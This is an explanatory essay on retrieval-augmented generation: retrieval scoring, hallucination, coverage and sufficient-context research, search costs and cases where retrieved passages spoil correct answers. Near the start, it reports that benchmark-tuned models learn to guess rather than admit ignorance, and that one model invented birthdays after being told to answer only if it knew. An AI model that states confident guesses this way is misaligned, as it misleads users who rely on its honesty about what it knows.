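# Retrieval-augmented generation as a grounding method: what it costs, when it abstains and which errors it misses

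## What retrieval-augmented generation is and why it is applied to every question

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) has a language model answer from documents. Before the model writes anything, a search component looks through a collection of texts for relevant material, which the system gives to the model along with the question. The answer should then rest on text that a reader can look up. Companies run staff and customer chatbots this way, and consumer assistants do something similar when they search the web. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that ChatGPT has browsing on by default, though many requests that developers send through OpenAI's API run without it.

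### Language models and what they get wrong

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model reproduces the patterns of an enormous body of text. Training also stores many facts in the weights. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, without being given a document. It is often enough to answer questions on familiar matters. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions with widely known answers, and even the weakest model got 98.5% right without search.

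Language models are less reliable on obscure facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. When they asked three popular models for the title of his dissertation, each gave a different wrong title. Researchers call this hallucination, which Kalai and colleagues define as producing plausible falsehoods.

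They explain that birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has rarely or never seen. For arbitrary facts like these, they derive that a model's error rate after initial training should be at least the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that developers tune for high scores learns to guess. This tendency persists in recent models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1, working without documents, declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

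### The pipeline, on one question

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They wanted to fix two weaknesses of the knowledge stored in a model's parameters: it is hard to revise, and it can't be traced to its source. To do this, they attached a searchable copy of Wikipedia to the model.

IBM Research's *What is retrieval-augmented generation?* illustrates the steps with Alice, an employee who wants to know whether she can take vacation in half-day increments. The store, or the collection of documents the retrieval system can search, is her employer's files. For a consumer assistant, it may be the whole open web.

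Before Alice asks anything, the system splits every document into passages, usually about a paragraph long, because the one line she needs would be hard to find in a whole handbook. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. The system then builds an index, a data structure that makes the passages quick to search.

When the question arrives, the retriever scores passages against it. The older way of scoring matches keywords, and its standard formula is BM25:

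$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word $t$ from question $q$ occurs in passage $d$, and $\text{IDF}(t)$ is a weight that grows as fewer passages contain the word. $|d|$ is the passage's length, $L$ is the average passage length, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants the builder picks. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition adds less than the one before, and matches count for less in long passages. In Alice's question, "vacation" and "half-day" account for nearly all of the score. If the handbook's rule reads "Staff may book annual leave in units of four hours", BM25 scores it close to zero even though it answers her question, because it contains neither word.

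Matching by embedding gets around the difference in wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and training arranges matters so that a question and a passage that answers it get similar lists. Lewis and colleagues used one network $\mathbf{q}$ for questions and another, $\mathbf{d}$, for passages, and made the probability of picking passage $z$ for question $x$ depend on the inner product of the two:

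$$p(z\mid x)\propto\exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^{\top}\mathbf{q}(x)\right)$$

"Vacation" and "annual leave" now land close together. Many systems run both kinds of matching and merge the lists.

The retriever returns the $k$ best passages, with $k$ often between five and a few dozen. The system pastes them into the prompt, the text that the model receives, usually with an instruction to answer from them. The model then generates its reply. In IBM's example, the passages come from the company's leave policy and from Alice's personnel file, which shows how many days of leave she has left. The chatbot adds links to both.

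The original design was more elaborate at this last step. Lewis and colleagues had the generator read each passage separately and then averaged the results, weighting each by the retriever's confidence in the passage:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k}p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

The 2020 system trained its question network and generator together, whereas most builders now leave the model as it is and put all the retrieved passages into one prompt. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, the 2020 system matched the reference answer exactly 44.5% of the time. T5-11B, which answered without retrieval, scored 34.5%, even though it had 11 billion weights and the 2020 system's generator had only 400 million.

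### Grounded is not the same as true

A grounded answer is one that the retrieved text supports. That leaves open whether the answer is true, since the text may be wrong, and a model may also state a truth that none of its passages contain. Suppose that Alice's company does allow half days:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | The system retrieves the current policy, which allows half days, and the answer is yes. | The system retrieves a superseded handbook that allows only full days, and the answer is no. |
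| **Not grounded** | The system retrieves only passages on sick pay. The model answers yes, as would be right at many companies, and happens to be right here. | The system retrieves only passages on sick pay, and the model answers that Alice must take whole weeks. |

True but ungrounded answers are not rare. Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved document contained the answer, which it could only do by using information stored in the generator's weights. IBM Research gives an example of an answer that is neither grounded nor true, in which a chatbot without retrieval tells Alice to take as long as she wants for maternity leave.

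A citation does not guarantee that a claim is correct either. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that described SimpleQA, a well-known set of factual questions, as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The model cited the right paper, with correct details, but that paper stresses that the answers should not change over time.

Studies use "hallucination" for different kinds of error in this table, which makes their figures hard to compare. Kalai and colleagues count falsehoods, while Fan and colleagues count any claim whose cited source does not exist or does not support it, even if the claim is true. Google's FACTS benchmark has separate tests for faithfulness to a supplied document and for parametric knowledge, as Hacks/Hackers reports in *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. Retrieval acts directly on grounding, but it improves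 truth only to the extent that the store is correct.

### When to retrieve

The 2020 system used blanket retrieval, which means it retrieved for every question, even those the model could already answer. Adaptive retrieval decides for each question whether to retrieve and how much. Iterative retrieval lets the model search again if it finds its evidence insufficient, and a designer can combine it with either blanket or adaptive retrieval. The automatic fact-checker in *HalluHard* uses iterative retrieval. It fetches five candidate sources for each claim, and a language model assesses whether they suffice. If they don't, the model rewrites the query and searches again, up to five times.

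The assistants sold by large developers mostly use adaptive retrieval, in which the model itself decides whether to search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested how well this works. They added 200 questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025 to their 200 familiar ones. As far as they could tell, the models' training had ended before those dates. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90 to 92% of the news questions and on only 2 of the 200 familiar ones, which is close to ideal.

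Mistral Small did not search on 152 of the 191 news questions for which it returned a usable response. On the 39 where it did search, it was right 38 times. (The comparison is a little unfair to it, because its instructions discouraged needless searching and GPT-5 mini, through a quirk of the test software, never received that sentence. But the sentence did permit searching for current information, which is what these questions asked for.)

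Even the two models that searched well relied partly on how the question was worded. Pathirage and Srijomkwan score each model from −1 to 1, adding points when it searches and correctly answers a news question and subtracting points for most news questions on which it doesn't search. The two models scored 0.83 to 0.85 when the question contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", and 0.57 to 0.58 when it didn't.

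Retrieving for every question is attractive in practice because the system does not have to estimate what the model knows. An adaptive system needs that estimate to decide when to retrieve, and a model that invents a birthday after being told to answer only if it knows is a doubtful source for it.

### What search does to the error rate

The clearest evidence that retrieval helps comes from running the same model on the same questions with and without search. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had its models answer open-ended factual prompts, split each answer into claims, and had its older model o3 check every claim on the web. The largest effects appeared on FActScore, a benchmark that asks for biographies of notable people. For gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, the share of claims found to contain errors fell from 3.7% without browsing to 1.0% with it. OpenAI also tested o3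 itself, which had a much higher error rate without browsing and improved by a similar factor.

*HalluHard* is deliberately harder. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research literature and programming, many of them on niche points, and had a second model ask follow-up questions. For all but the programming questions, they checked whether the cited sources supported each claim. Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate, but about three claims in ten were still hallucinated.

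Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *WildSEEK*, which took its queries from real conversations with chatbots. They expected search to raise factual accuracy, but on plain factual queries only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lighter model, improved by a statistically significant margin. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower with search.

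| Test | Model | Measure | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (OpenAI) | gpt-5-thinking | claims with errors | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Biographies (OpenAI) | o3 | claims with errors | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| Niche questions (Fan and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 | hallucinated claims | about 60% | about 30% |
| News after training (Pathirage and Srijomkwan) | GPT-5 mini | correct answers | 37% | 83% |
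| Users' factual queries (Ceron and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | factuality score, 0 to 1 | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| Users' factual queries (Ceron and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | factuality score, 0 to 1 | 0.878 | 0.852 |
| Users' factual queries (Ceron and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | factuality score, 0 to 1 | 0.867 | 0.916 |

The news result counts a refusal to answer as incorrect, and without search GPT-5 mini declined about half the questions. With search, its wrong answers fell from roughly 14% of the questions to 3%, so most of the rise in accuracy from 37% to 83% came from correctly answering questions it had declined without search. This is a useful benefit, but it is different from preventing false answers.

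Newer models show the same pattern on questions that need fresh information, at least in a vendor's test. Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026) reports that search raised the accuracy of four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, by 34 to 76 percentage points and narrowed the gap between the best and worst from 48 points to 6. Developers' own recent figures are less useful here because they don't isolate the effect of search. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) puts GPT-5.2 Thinking's share of false claims below 1% in five subject areas with browsing on, but doesn't compare this with its share with browsing off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures errors on conversations that users had flagged as faulty and compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

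Together, the tests suggest that retrieval helps most on subjects the model knows little about, such as recent events and niche topics, and helps little on ordinary questions that a strong model already answers well. Defenders of retrieving for every question can accept this and still argue that nobody knows in advance which kind of question will come next, so a system may as well always retrieve if it never makes answers worse.

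### The argument for retrieving every time

Spelled out, the case for retrieving on every question and then relying on the result has four premises:

1. The store holds the evidence the answer needs, and the retriever finds it. The model then has what researchers call sufficient context, retrieved text with enough information in it to answer the question.
2. The errors that retrieval prevents are worth its cost, even counting the questions that the model would have answered correctly from memory.
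3. When the evidence is missing, the response acknowledges this and withholds an answer, which is known as abstention.
4. Any error that remains shows up when somebody compares the answer with the retrieved text.

If all four premises hold, every question leads to a correct answer, an admission that the system doesn't know, or a mistake that a careful reader can catch, at an acceptable cost. The following sections test the premises in this order.

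## Coverage: whether the evidence an answer needs is found

The first premise concerns what people often call coverage, which can mean at least four things. A system can have one without the others. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) uses a question that shows the differences well: "When was *Parasite*'s director born?" Answering it from documents takes two facts, that Bong Joon-ho directed the film and that he was born in 1969.

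1. The facts are in the store. If the store is a film magazine's archive, some article in it has to give Bong's year of birth.
2. The retriever returns them. The passage with the birth year may never mention *Parasite*, and the question never mentions Bong, so dozens of reviews of the film may rank above it.
3. The returned text suffices to answer the question. A passage that names the director and another about an award the film won in 2019 are both on topic, but nobody could work out a birth year from them.
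4. The returned text supports every claim in the answer. A chatty reply might add where Bong studied and what his first film was. The question didn't ask for either, so the retriever had no reason to look for them.

*Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) presents a system that answers questions about pictures using Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata. A manual review of 1,200 of its wrong answers gives a rough breakdown of such failures. In 26% of them, the person or thing in question was missing from the system's store, so a better retriever would not have helped. In 12%, the store had it but the retriever missed it, and in 8% the system retrieved the right text and still answered wrongly. The rest involved multi-step or ambiguous questions, misread text in the picture, or unclear causes.

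### Why the retriever always returns something

A standard retriever returns the $k$ best passages even if none of them is useful. If the film archive lacks Bong's birth year, the system still gets five passages, probably about *Parasite* and its awards. Chen and colleagues contrast this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it doesn't hold the requested page.

A minimum retrieval score can let through passages that lack the answer, because the score measures how closely a passage resembles the question. Chen and colleagues tested a simple measure of resemblance, the share of the question's words that occur in the passage, on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They checked how often it ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.993 when the unanswerable questions had nothing to do with the passage, but only 0.573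 when people had written them about the passage.

A cut-off would therefore catch questions far outside the store's subject but let through passages that are on topic and lack the answer. Retrievers tend to return such passages because they select for resemblance to the question. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its code. A passage that explains what a 404 error is and lists its usual causes is highly relevant, but it does not name a laboratory.

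### Rare names

Retrieval should help most with obscure people and things, which models know least about. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) found that embedding retrievers of the time did poorly on these. They turned facts from Wikidata into 24 types of simple question, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?", and measured how often the top 20 passages contained the answer. DPR, on which Lewis and colleagues had based their retriever, succeeded on 49.7% of the questions, while BM25, the keyword formula, succeeded on 72.0%. On questions about birthplaces, DPR succeeded on 25.4% and BM25 on 75.3%.

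DPR did well on the people and things that Wikipedia links to most often but got worse quickly on rarer ones, while BM25 was much less sensitive to rarity. BM25 gives rare words a high weight, so a rare name is an almost ideal keyword. But an embedding compresses a whole passage into a fixed number of values, which can lose the exact wording. The survey *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) calls this "lexical collapse".

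Unfamiliar names explained only part of DPR's failures. Sciavolino and colleagues trained DPR further on birthplace questions that shared no names with the test questions, and its success rate on birthplace questions rose from 25.4% to 73.9%. Training only the network that embeds passages gave nearly all of this gain, while training only the one that embeds questions gave less than half. Before the extra training, the embeddings of passages that answered birthplace questions were so similar that the retriever could hardly distinguish one person's from another's. Across all 24 question types, however, DPR's average success rate rose only to 56.2%, and its success rate on Natural Questions fell from 80.1% to 62.8%.

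Yamada, Ri and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers*, found that several newer embedding retrievers had roughly caught up with BM25 on this test. They also built KPR, a retriever that recognises names in the text and adds a separately stored embedding for each. A builder can update these embeddings without retraining. The table gives the share of questions for which the top 20 passages included the answer.

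| Retriever | Tested by | Natural Questions | Simple questions about entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | Sciavolino and colleagues | 80.1% | 49.7% |
| BM25 | Sciavolino and colleagues | 64.4% | 72.0% |
| BM25 | Yamada and colleagues | 59.1% | 71.2% |
| bge-base | Yamada and colleagues | 82.3% | 71.0% |
| e5-base | Yamada and colleagues | 86.2% | 72.4% |
| KPR on bge-base | Yamada and colleagues | 82.4% | 76.8% |

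Combining keywords with embeddings also helps. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) reports 73.3% on the entity questions for DPR and BM25 together, against 56.6% for a version of DPR alone. *Think Before You Link* (2026) covers entity linking, or working out which person or thing a text refers to, in five Asian languages. Embedding search beat BM25 on rare entities by more than 6%, but the best embedding system still got 31.1% of rare entities wrong, against 8.4% of the others. So embedding search has mostly lost its old disadvantage against keywords, but rare names remain hard. The best retriever in the table misses the answer to almost a quarter of very simple questions.

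Embedding retrievers also inherit a bias from their underlying language models towards answers those models rate as likely. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested eight retrievers on pairs of one-sentence passages that differed only in the answer they contained, with one answer rated more likely than the other by the retriever's underlying model. All eight retrievers scored the passage with the likelier answer higher more often than chance, and the bias grew with the strength of the model's expectation. When the expectation was strong, retrievers also gave higher scores to passages that contained the expected answer but were about a different relation, such as a person's place of death when the question asked for the place of birth.

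The correlations were modest, between 0.13 and 0.52, and the passages were artificial. But the direction of the bias is a problem for retrieval as a grounding method, because it favours passages that agree with what a model has already learned, and can favour outdated ones when facts have changed. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that retrievers also favour short passages, matches near the start of a passage and literal repetition of the question's words, and that passages with these features can outrank the one with the evidence.

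### What a single embedding can represent

Some questions need a particular combination of passages, such as a question about films from 2019 whose directors were born in 1969. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that embeddings of a given length can return only so many combinations. Suppose that a store has $n$ passages, that each passage and each question is a vector of length 1 with $d$ numbers, and that the score is their inner product. Suppose also that for every possible set of $k$ passages, some question scores all of them at least $2\gamma$ above every other passage. Then

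$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof uses the fact that two questions that return different sets must have vectors at least $2\gamma$ apart. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ sets, so there must be that many question vectors, but a $d$-dimensional space has room for only a limited number of points that far apart.

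With $\gamma=0.1$, returning every possible set of 1,000 passages from a million takes at least 3,296 numbers per embedding. Weller and colleagues note that web-scale search mostly uses embeddings of fewer than 1,000 numbers and that the largest research models use about 4,096. A RAG system typically retrieves a handful of passages, and with $k=10$ the minimum is only 81 numbers, even with a billion passages. Real embeddings would need more than this minimum, but users don't ask for every possible combination.

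The experimental results are more worrying than the theorem. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short profiles of people and their likes, and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct profiles. The best embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct profiles into their top 100 results, while BM25 found nearly all of them. On a version with only 46 profiles, no embedding model got all the correct ones into its top 20.

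Embedding length cannot explain that last result, because Weller and colleagues showed that 12 numbers per embedding are enough for the 46 profiles, and the models' embeddings had up to 4,096. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites two later studies that also found geometry was not the main obstacle. It adds that retrievers often do far worse than their document embeddings would allow on realistic benchmarks as well. The bottleneck there is learning to turn a question into the right vector, which can be computationally hard.

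The alternatives also have limits. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked things in the small set with synonyms, BM25's score fell by 89%, to below those of most embedding models. Some retrievers store several vectors per passage. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that for certain collections this takes exponentially less space than a single vector. Multi-vector retrievers did better on the profiles but were far from solving the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it read all 46 profiles at once, but a large store doesn't fit in a prompt, so a model can read only the passages that a retriever has already selected.

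### Sufficient context

Suppose that the retriever has done its work and returned some passages. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, asked whether such text contains enough to answer the question. They define sufficiency for a question $Q$ and a retrieved text $C$:

$$(Q,C)\text{ is sufficient}\iff\text{some answer }A'\text{ to }Q\text{ is plausible given }C$$

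A "plausible" answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. It needn't be true, so the superseded handbook at Alice's company would count as sufficient context.

The definition lets a reader combine up to four facts but not guess the links between them. For example, a reader can't conclude where Bob was born from "Bob's mother was born in New York." Text that leaves the answer ambiguous is also insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille would make the text sufficient.

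To apply this to thousands of cases, Joren and colleagues built an automatic rater by prompting Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model lists the smaller questions that lead to the answer, works through them using the text, and then labels the text sufficient or insufficient. It isn't given the correct answer, so a working system could use it too. On 115 cases that people had labelled, the rater matched their labels 93% of the time. Checking only whether the text contained the correct answer matched them 81% of the time.

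The rater found insufficient context in a large share of three well-known benchmarks:

- For FreshQA, which asks about things that change over time and comes with hand-picked web pages, the share was about 23%.
- For HotpotQA, where the researchers retrieved the top five passages from Wikipedia, it was about 56%.
- For MuSiQue, where each question chains two to four facts and comes with 20 fixed snippets, it was 55%.

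The MuSiQue figure is odd because Joren and colleagues used only the questions that are supposed to be answerable from the snippets. Either the snippets are worse than they should be, or the rater misses some of the longer chains of reasoning.

Leading models of the time (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) still answered correctly in 35 to 62% of the cases that the rater labelled insufficient. In the 52 cases that people labelled insufficient, five models, including those three, were right only 8 to 23% of the time. Those questions were different and deliberately hard, so the two ranges aren't directly comparable. But the rater's mistakes probably account for some of the higher range, so I would not use it to measure how often models answer correctly without sufficient evidence.

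### Why an insufficient passage can help

Part of the explanation is that models can answer many questions without retrieved text, and Joren and colleagues think this accounts for most of the correct answers. But models also got some questions right with insufficient text that they had got wrong with no text. Some of these were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions or questions with few possible answers. In others, the text supplied one of the facts needed and the model supplied the rest. One question was which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text listed the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, which the model had to supply itself.

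The *Parasite* question can work the same way. A model may be able to give Bong Joon-ho's birth year but fail to connect him with the film, and a passage that names the director is then enough for it to answer. The answer is true but not grounded, because the year isn't in the passages. Discarding every insufficient passage would lose such answers, but counting them as retrieval successes would overstate how much evidence the system found.

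### Judging sufficiency before the model answers

Chen and colleagues took the idea further by asking whether a small program that needs little compute could check that the evidence is sufficient before the main model writes anything. They distinguish three ways in which evidence falls short: it misses part of the question, it is on topic but contains no answer, or it is spread over several passages that a reader has to combine. Their program, RINSE, has a component for each. One checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, another looks for text that could serve as an answer, and a small language model reads the passages together. RINSE adds up the three scores with equal weights.

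They tested RINSE on pairs made from the same example, one with sufficient evidence and one without, and counted how often the sufficient side scored higher. RINSE averaged 0.837 over six datasets, where chance is 0.5. Joren and colleagues' prompt, run on the much newer GPT-6 Luna, averaged 0.784. Depending on the dataset, Luna gave both sides the same verdict in 26 to 57% of pairs, so one verdict in each of those pairs was wrong. These results are much less favourable than the 93% agreement on 115 cases, and they suggest that near misses are still hard to recognise.

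RINSE takes about 37 milliseconds per question, so a system can run it on every question. On pairs of passage sets returned by real retrievers, its lead over Luna shrank, with scores of 0.813 and 0.800. It did worst on SQuAD 2.0, scoring 0.684 against Luna's 0.799. It also produces only a ranking score, so the designer must decide how much evidence is enough.

### Evidence for every claim

Whether context is sufficient depends on the question and the text, so sufficiency doesn't show whether the extra claims in a long answer are supported. The two passages that establish Bong's birth year are sufficient for that question, but a reply that also describes his studies and first film goes beyond them.

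Retrieving all the evidence an answer needs is much harder than retrieving some of it. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval on a fictional company's documents, with the evidence for each question marked in advance. In their smallest store, BM25's top five passages included at least one marked passage for 94.7% of the answerable questions, but every marked passage for only 56.4%. These figures cover only the evidence for the expected answer, and a reply that includes further claims needs evidence for those too. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of being supported, an answer with ten claims would be fully supported only about 35% of the time.

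### What a larger store buys

A bigger store, or the open web, might improve coverage, and there is good evidence that size helps. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, found that performance on language modelling and several other tasks kept improving as the store grew, without obvious saturation.

In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) divided 264 million web pages into 12 equal parts and let the retriever search one part, then two, and so on. With a model of 4 billion weights, exact matches on Natural Questions rose from 28.5% with one part to 34.4% with four, but only to 34.9% with all twelve. With two parts, this model outperformed one twice its size that searched a single part. As the store grew, the retrieved text was more likely to contain the answer, while the models' success in using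 such text stayed about the same. After the store had grown about fivefold, further gains were too small to distinguish from zero.

Wang and colleagues ran the opposite experiment. They kept the questions and the evidence fixed and grew the store around them from 1,144 documents to 511,959. BM25's score for correct and complete answers fell from 74.7 to 50.5, and that of embedding retrieval fell from 58.1 to 29.9. The model still received only five passages, and every added document competed for those places. (The comparison between the two methods favours BM25, because the questions contain exact terms and the store contains decoys with similar meanings. But both declined.)

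The two results are compatible because Ning and colleagues added pages with new evidence, while the documents Wang and colleagues added only competed with the existing ones for retrieval. The new evidence was often for facts that many websites repeat, such as which soft drink used the slogan "Obey your thirst". A growing store will usually add both kinds of document, so it should help most with widely repeated facts and least with a fact that only one document states. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) makes the related point that adding retrieval doesn't close the gap in a model's knowledge of rare entities if the retriever also has trouble finding them.

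The open web has the same problem on a larger scale, and it doesn't contain Alice's personnel file. Even with web search, answers to Fan and colleagues' niche questions still contained many hallucinated claims.

Searching repeatedly works better than searching once. On a sample of 150 questions, Wang and colleagues let a model run BM25 searches, read the results and reword its queries. With the full store, it scored 69.4, compared with 54.8 for a single search. This gain recovered more than half of what the single search had lost as the store grew. Repeated searching also used about 17 times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per question.

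## The cost of retrieving for every question

A system that retrieves for every question runs searches even when the model would have answered correctly from memory. The second premise is that retrieval prevents enough errors to justify searching every time. Developers charge for the search and for the text the model then reads. The user waits longer, and somebody has to store the index and keep it current. The least visible drawback is that retrieved passages sometimes lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

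### Prices and waiting times

The large developers charge similar fees for web search. OpenAI's price list *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing* both give 10 dollars per 1,000 searches, or one cent each. Google allows 5,000 free searches a month across its Gemini 3 models and then charges 14 dollars per 1,000. A single request to Gemini can trigger several searches, and Google charges for each one.

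| Model | Search fee per 1,000 | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Output tokens that cost as much as one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 10 | 8 | 40 | 250 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 10 | 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 | 8 | 40 | 250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 500 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 20,000 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14 | 0.75 | 3.75 | about 3,700 |

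(Prices are in US dollars. Haiku's apply to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's token prices double on 1 January 2027.)

OpenAI and Anthropic also charge for the retrieved text, at the model's usual input rate. Anthropic puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens, so five pages come to 12,500. On Claude Fable 5.2, one search and five pages cost 11 cents, including 10 cents for reading the pages. A 200-token answer from memory costs less than one cent, so retrieval makes the question about 15 times as expensive. On the much cheaper Haiku 5.5, the same search and pages cost just over one cent, nearly all of it the search fee. That is still more than 100 times the price of the answer. Anthropic charges for the results as input again in each later turn of the conversation, although a developer who caches them pays as little as a fortieth of the normal rate.

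Searching a company's own files is cheaper. OpenAI charges a quarter of a cent per file search and 10 cents a day for each gigabyte stored after the first. Storing a 100-gigabyte index costs about 10 dollars a day, which adds 10 cents per question at 100 questions a day and a negligible amount at 100,000. This doesn't include search fees or the staff time needed to replace outdated handbooks.

Retrieval also takes time. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, timed two open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights) on a single data-centre chip. They estimate that Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, takes 107 milliseconds to answer a trivia question from memory and 201 milliseconds when it first retrieves five Wikipedia passages. For Qwen3-32B, the times are 394 and 795 milliseconds. The search takes only 27 milliseconds with the index in the chip's own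 memory, but a call to a web search service would take longer.

### Tokens Per Correctness

To compare these costs with the benefits, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, propose a measure called Tokens Per Correctness (TPC):

$$\text{TPC}=\frac{\sum_q\left(g_q+0.25\,x_q+500\,s_q\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For each question $q$, the model generates $g_q$ tokens and reads $x_q$ tokens, and $s_q$ is the number of searches. The weights convert these three counts into the price of generated tokens. A response is correct if it answers an answerable question correctly or declines an unanswerable one. A lower TPC is better.

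Suppose that a model answers ten questions from memory, reading 100 tokens and generating 200 for each. Each question adds 200 for generation and 25 for reading, so the total for all ten is 2,250. If six answers are right, TPC is 375. Now suppose that the system searches once per question and adds 1,200 tokens of passages. Each question then adds 200 for generation, 325 for reading and 500 for the search, so the total is 10,250. If eight answers are right, TPC is about 1,281, more than three times as high. Even this increase understates what the improvement requires, because the two extra correct answers add 8,000 to the total, or 4,000 each.

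Xie and colleagues tested nine models on 1,188 questions. TPC averaged 381.9 without search and 765.0 with it, while the share of answerable questions that the models got right rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. Working back from the figures for each model, every additional correct response cost roughly 6,400 tokens, about 17 times the average cost of a correct response without search. (This is harsh on search, because half of the questions had no answer and search made the models worse at declining those.)

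These models decided for themselves when to search. On the questions they got right, six of the models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.364 would have been enough. Searching at least once for every question would probably have used more resources.

Models use more tokens when the evidence is poor because they keep searching. When Xie and colleagues replaced an up-to-date Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages, average tokens per correct response (TPC) rose 3.6 times, and accuracy on answerable questions fell slightly, from 71.4% to 70.1%. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research, which is built for long research tasks, had the highest TPC, at about 38,900. That was more than 221 times the TPC of GPT-4o-mini without search.

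The weight of 500 per search is questionable. Xie and colleagues derive it from GPT-4o-mini's price of 60 cents per million output tokens and a search price of 5 dollars per 1,000, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens. At current prices, 500 is exactly right for Claude Opus 5.5, double what it should be for Fable 5.2, and a fortieth of what it should be for Haiku 5.5. The conclusion that search raises the cost of a correct response still holds, since a higher weight would only strengthen it for the cheap models. But the size of the increase depends heavily on which model a developer uses.

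### Answers that retrieval spoils

An average like TPC doesn't show whether retrieval gained a few answers and lost none, or gained many and lost nearly as many. Dong and colleagues therefore report two rates. The rescue rate is the share of all questions that retrieval turns from wrong to right, and the harm rate is the share it turns from right to wrong.

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) show that retrieval can cause errors on questions a model could answer from memory. Llama-2-13B, an older open-weight model, could name the actor who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*, but got the question wrong after reading a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a character called Cooper. The researchers also looked at Natural Questions items that the model got right without retrieval and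 wrong with a low-ranked search result. The wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of these cases, compared with 37% when the passage was random. Irrelevant text can therefore mislead a model even when it doesn't contain the wrong answer.

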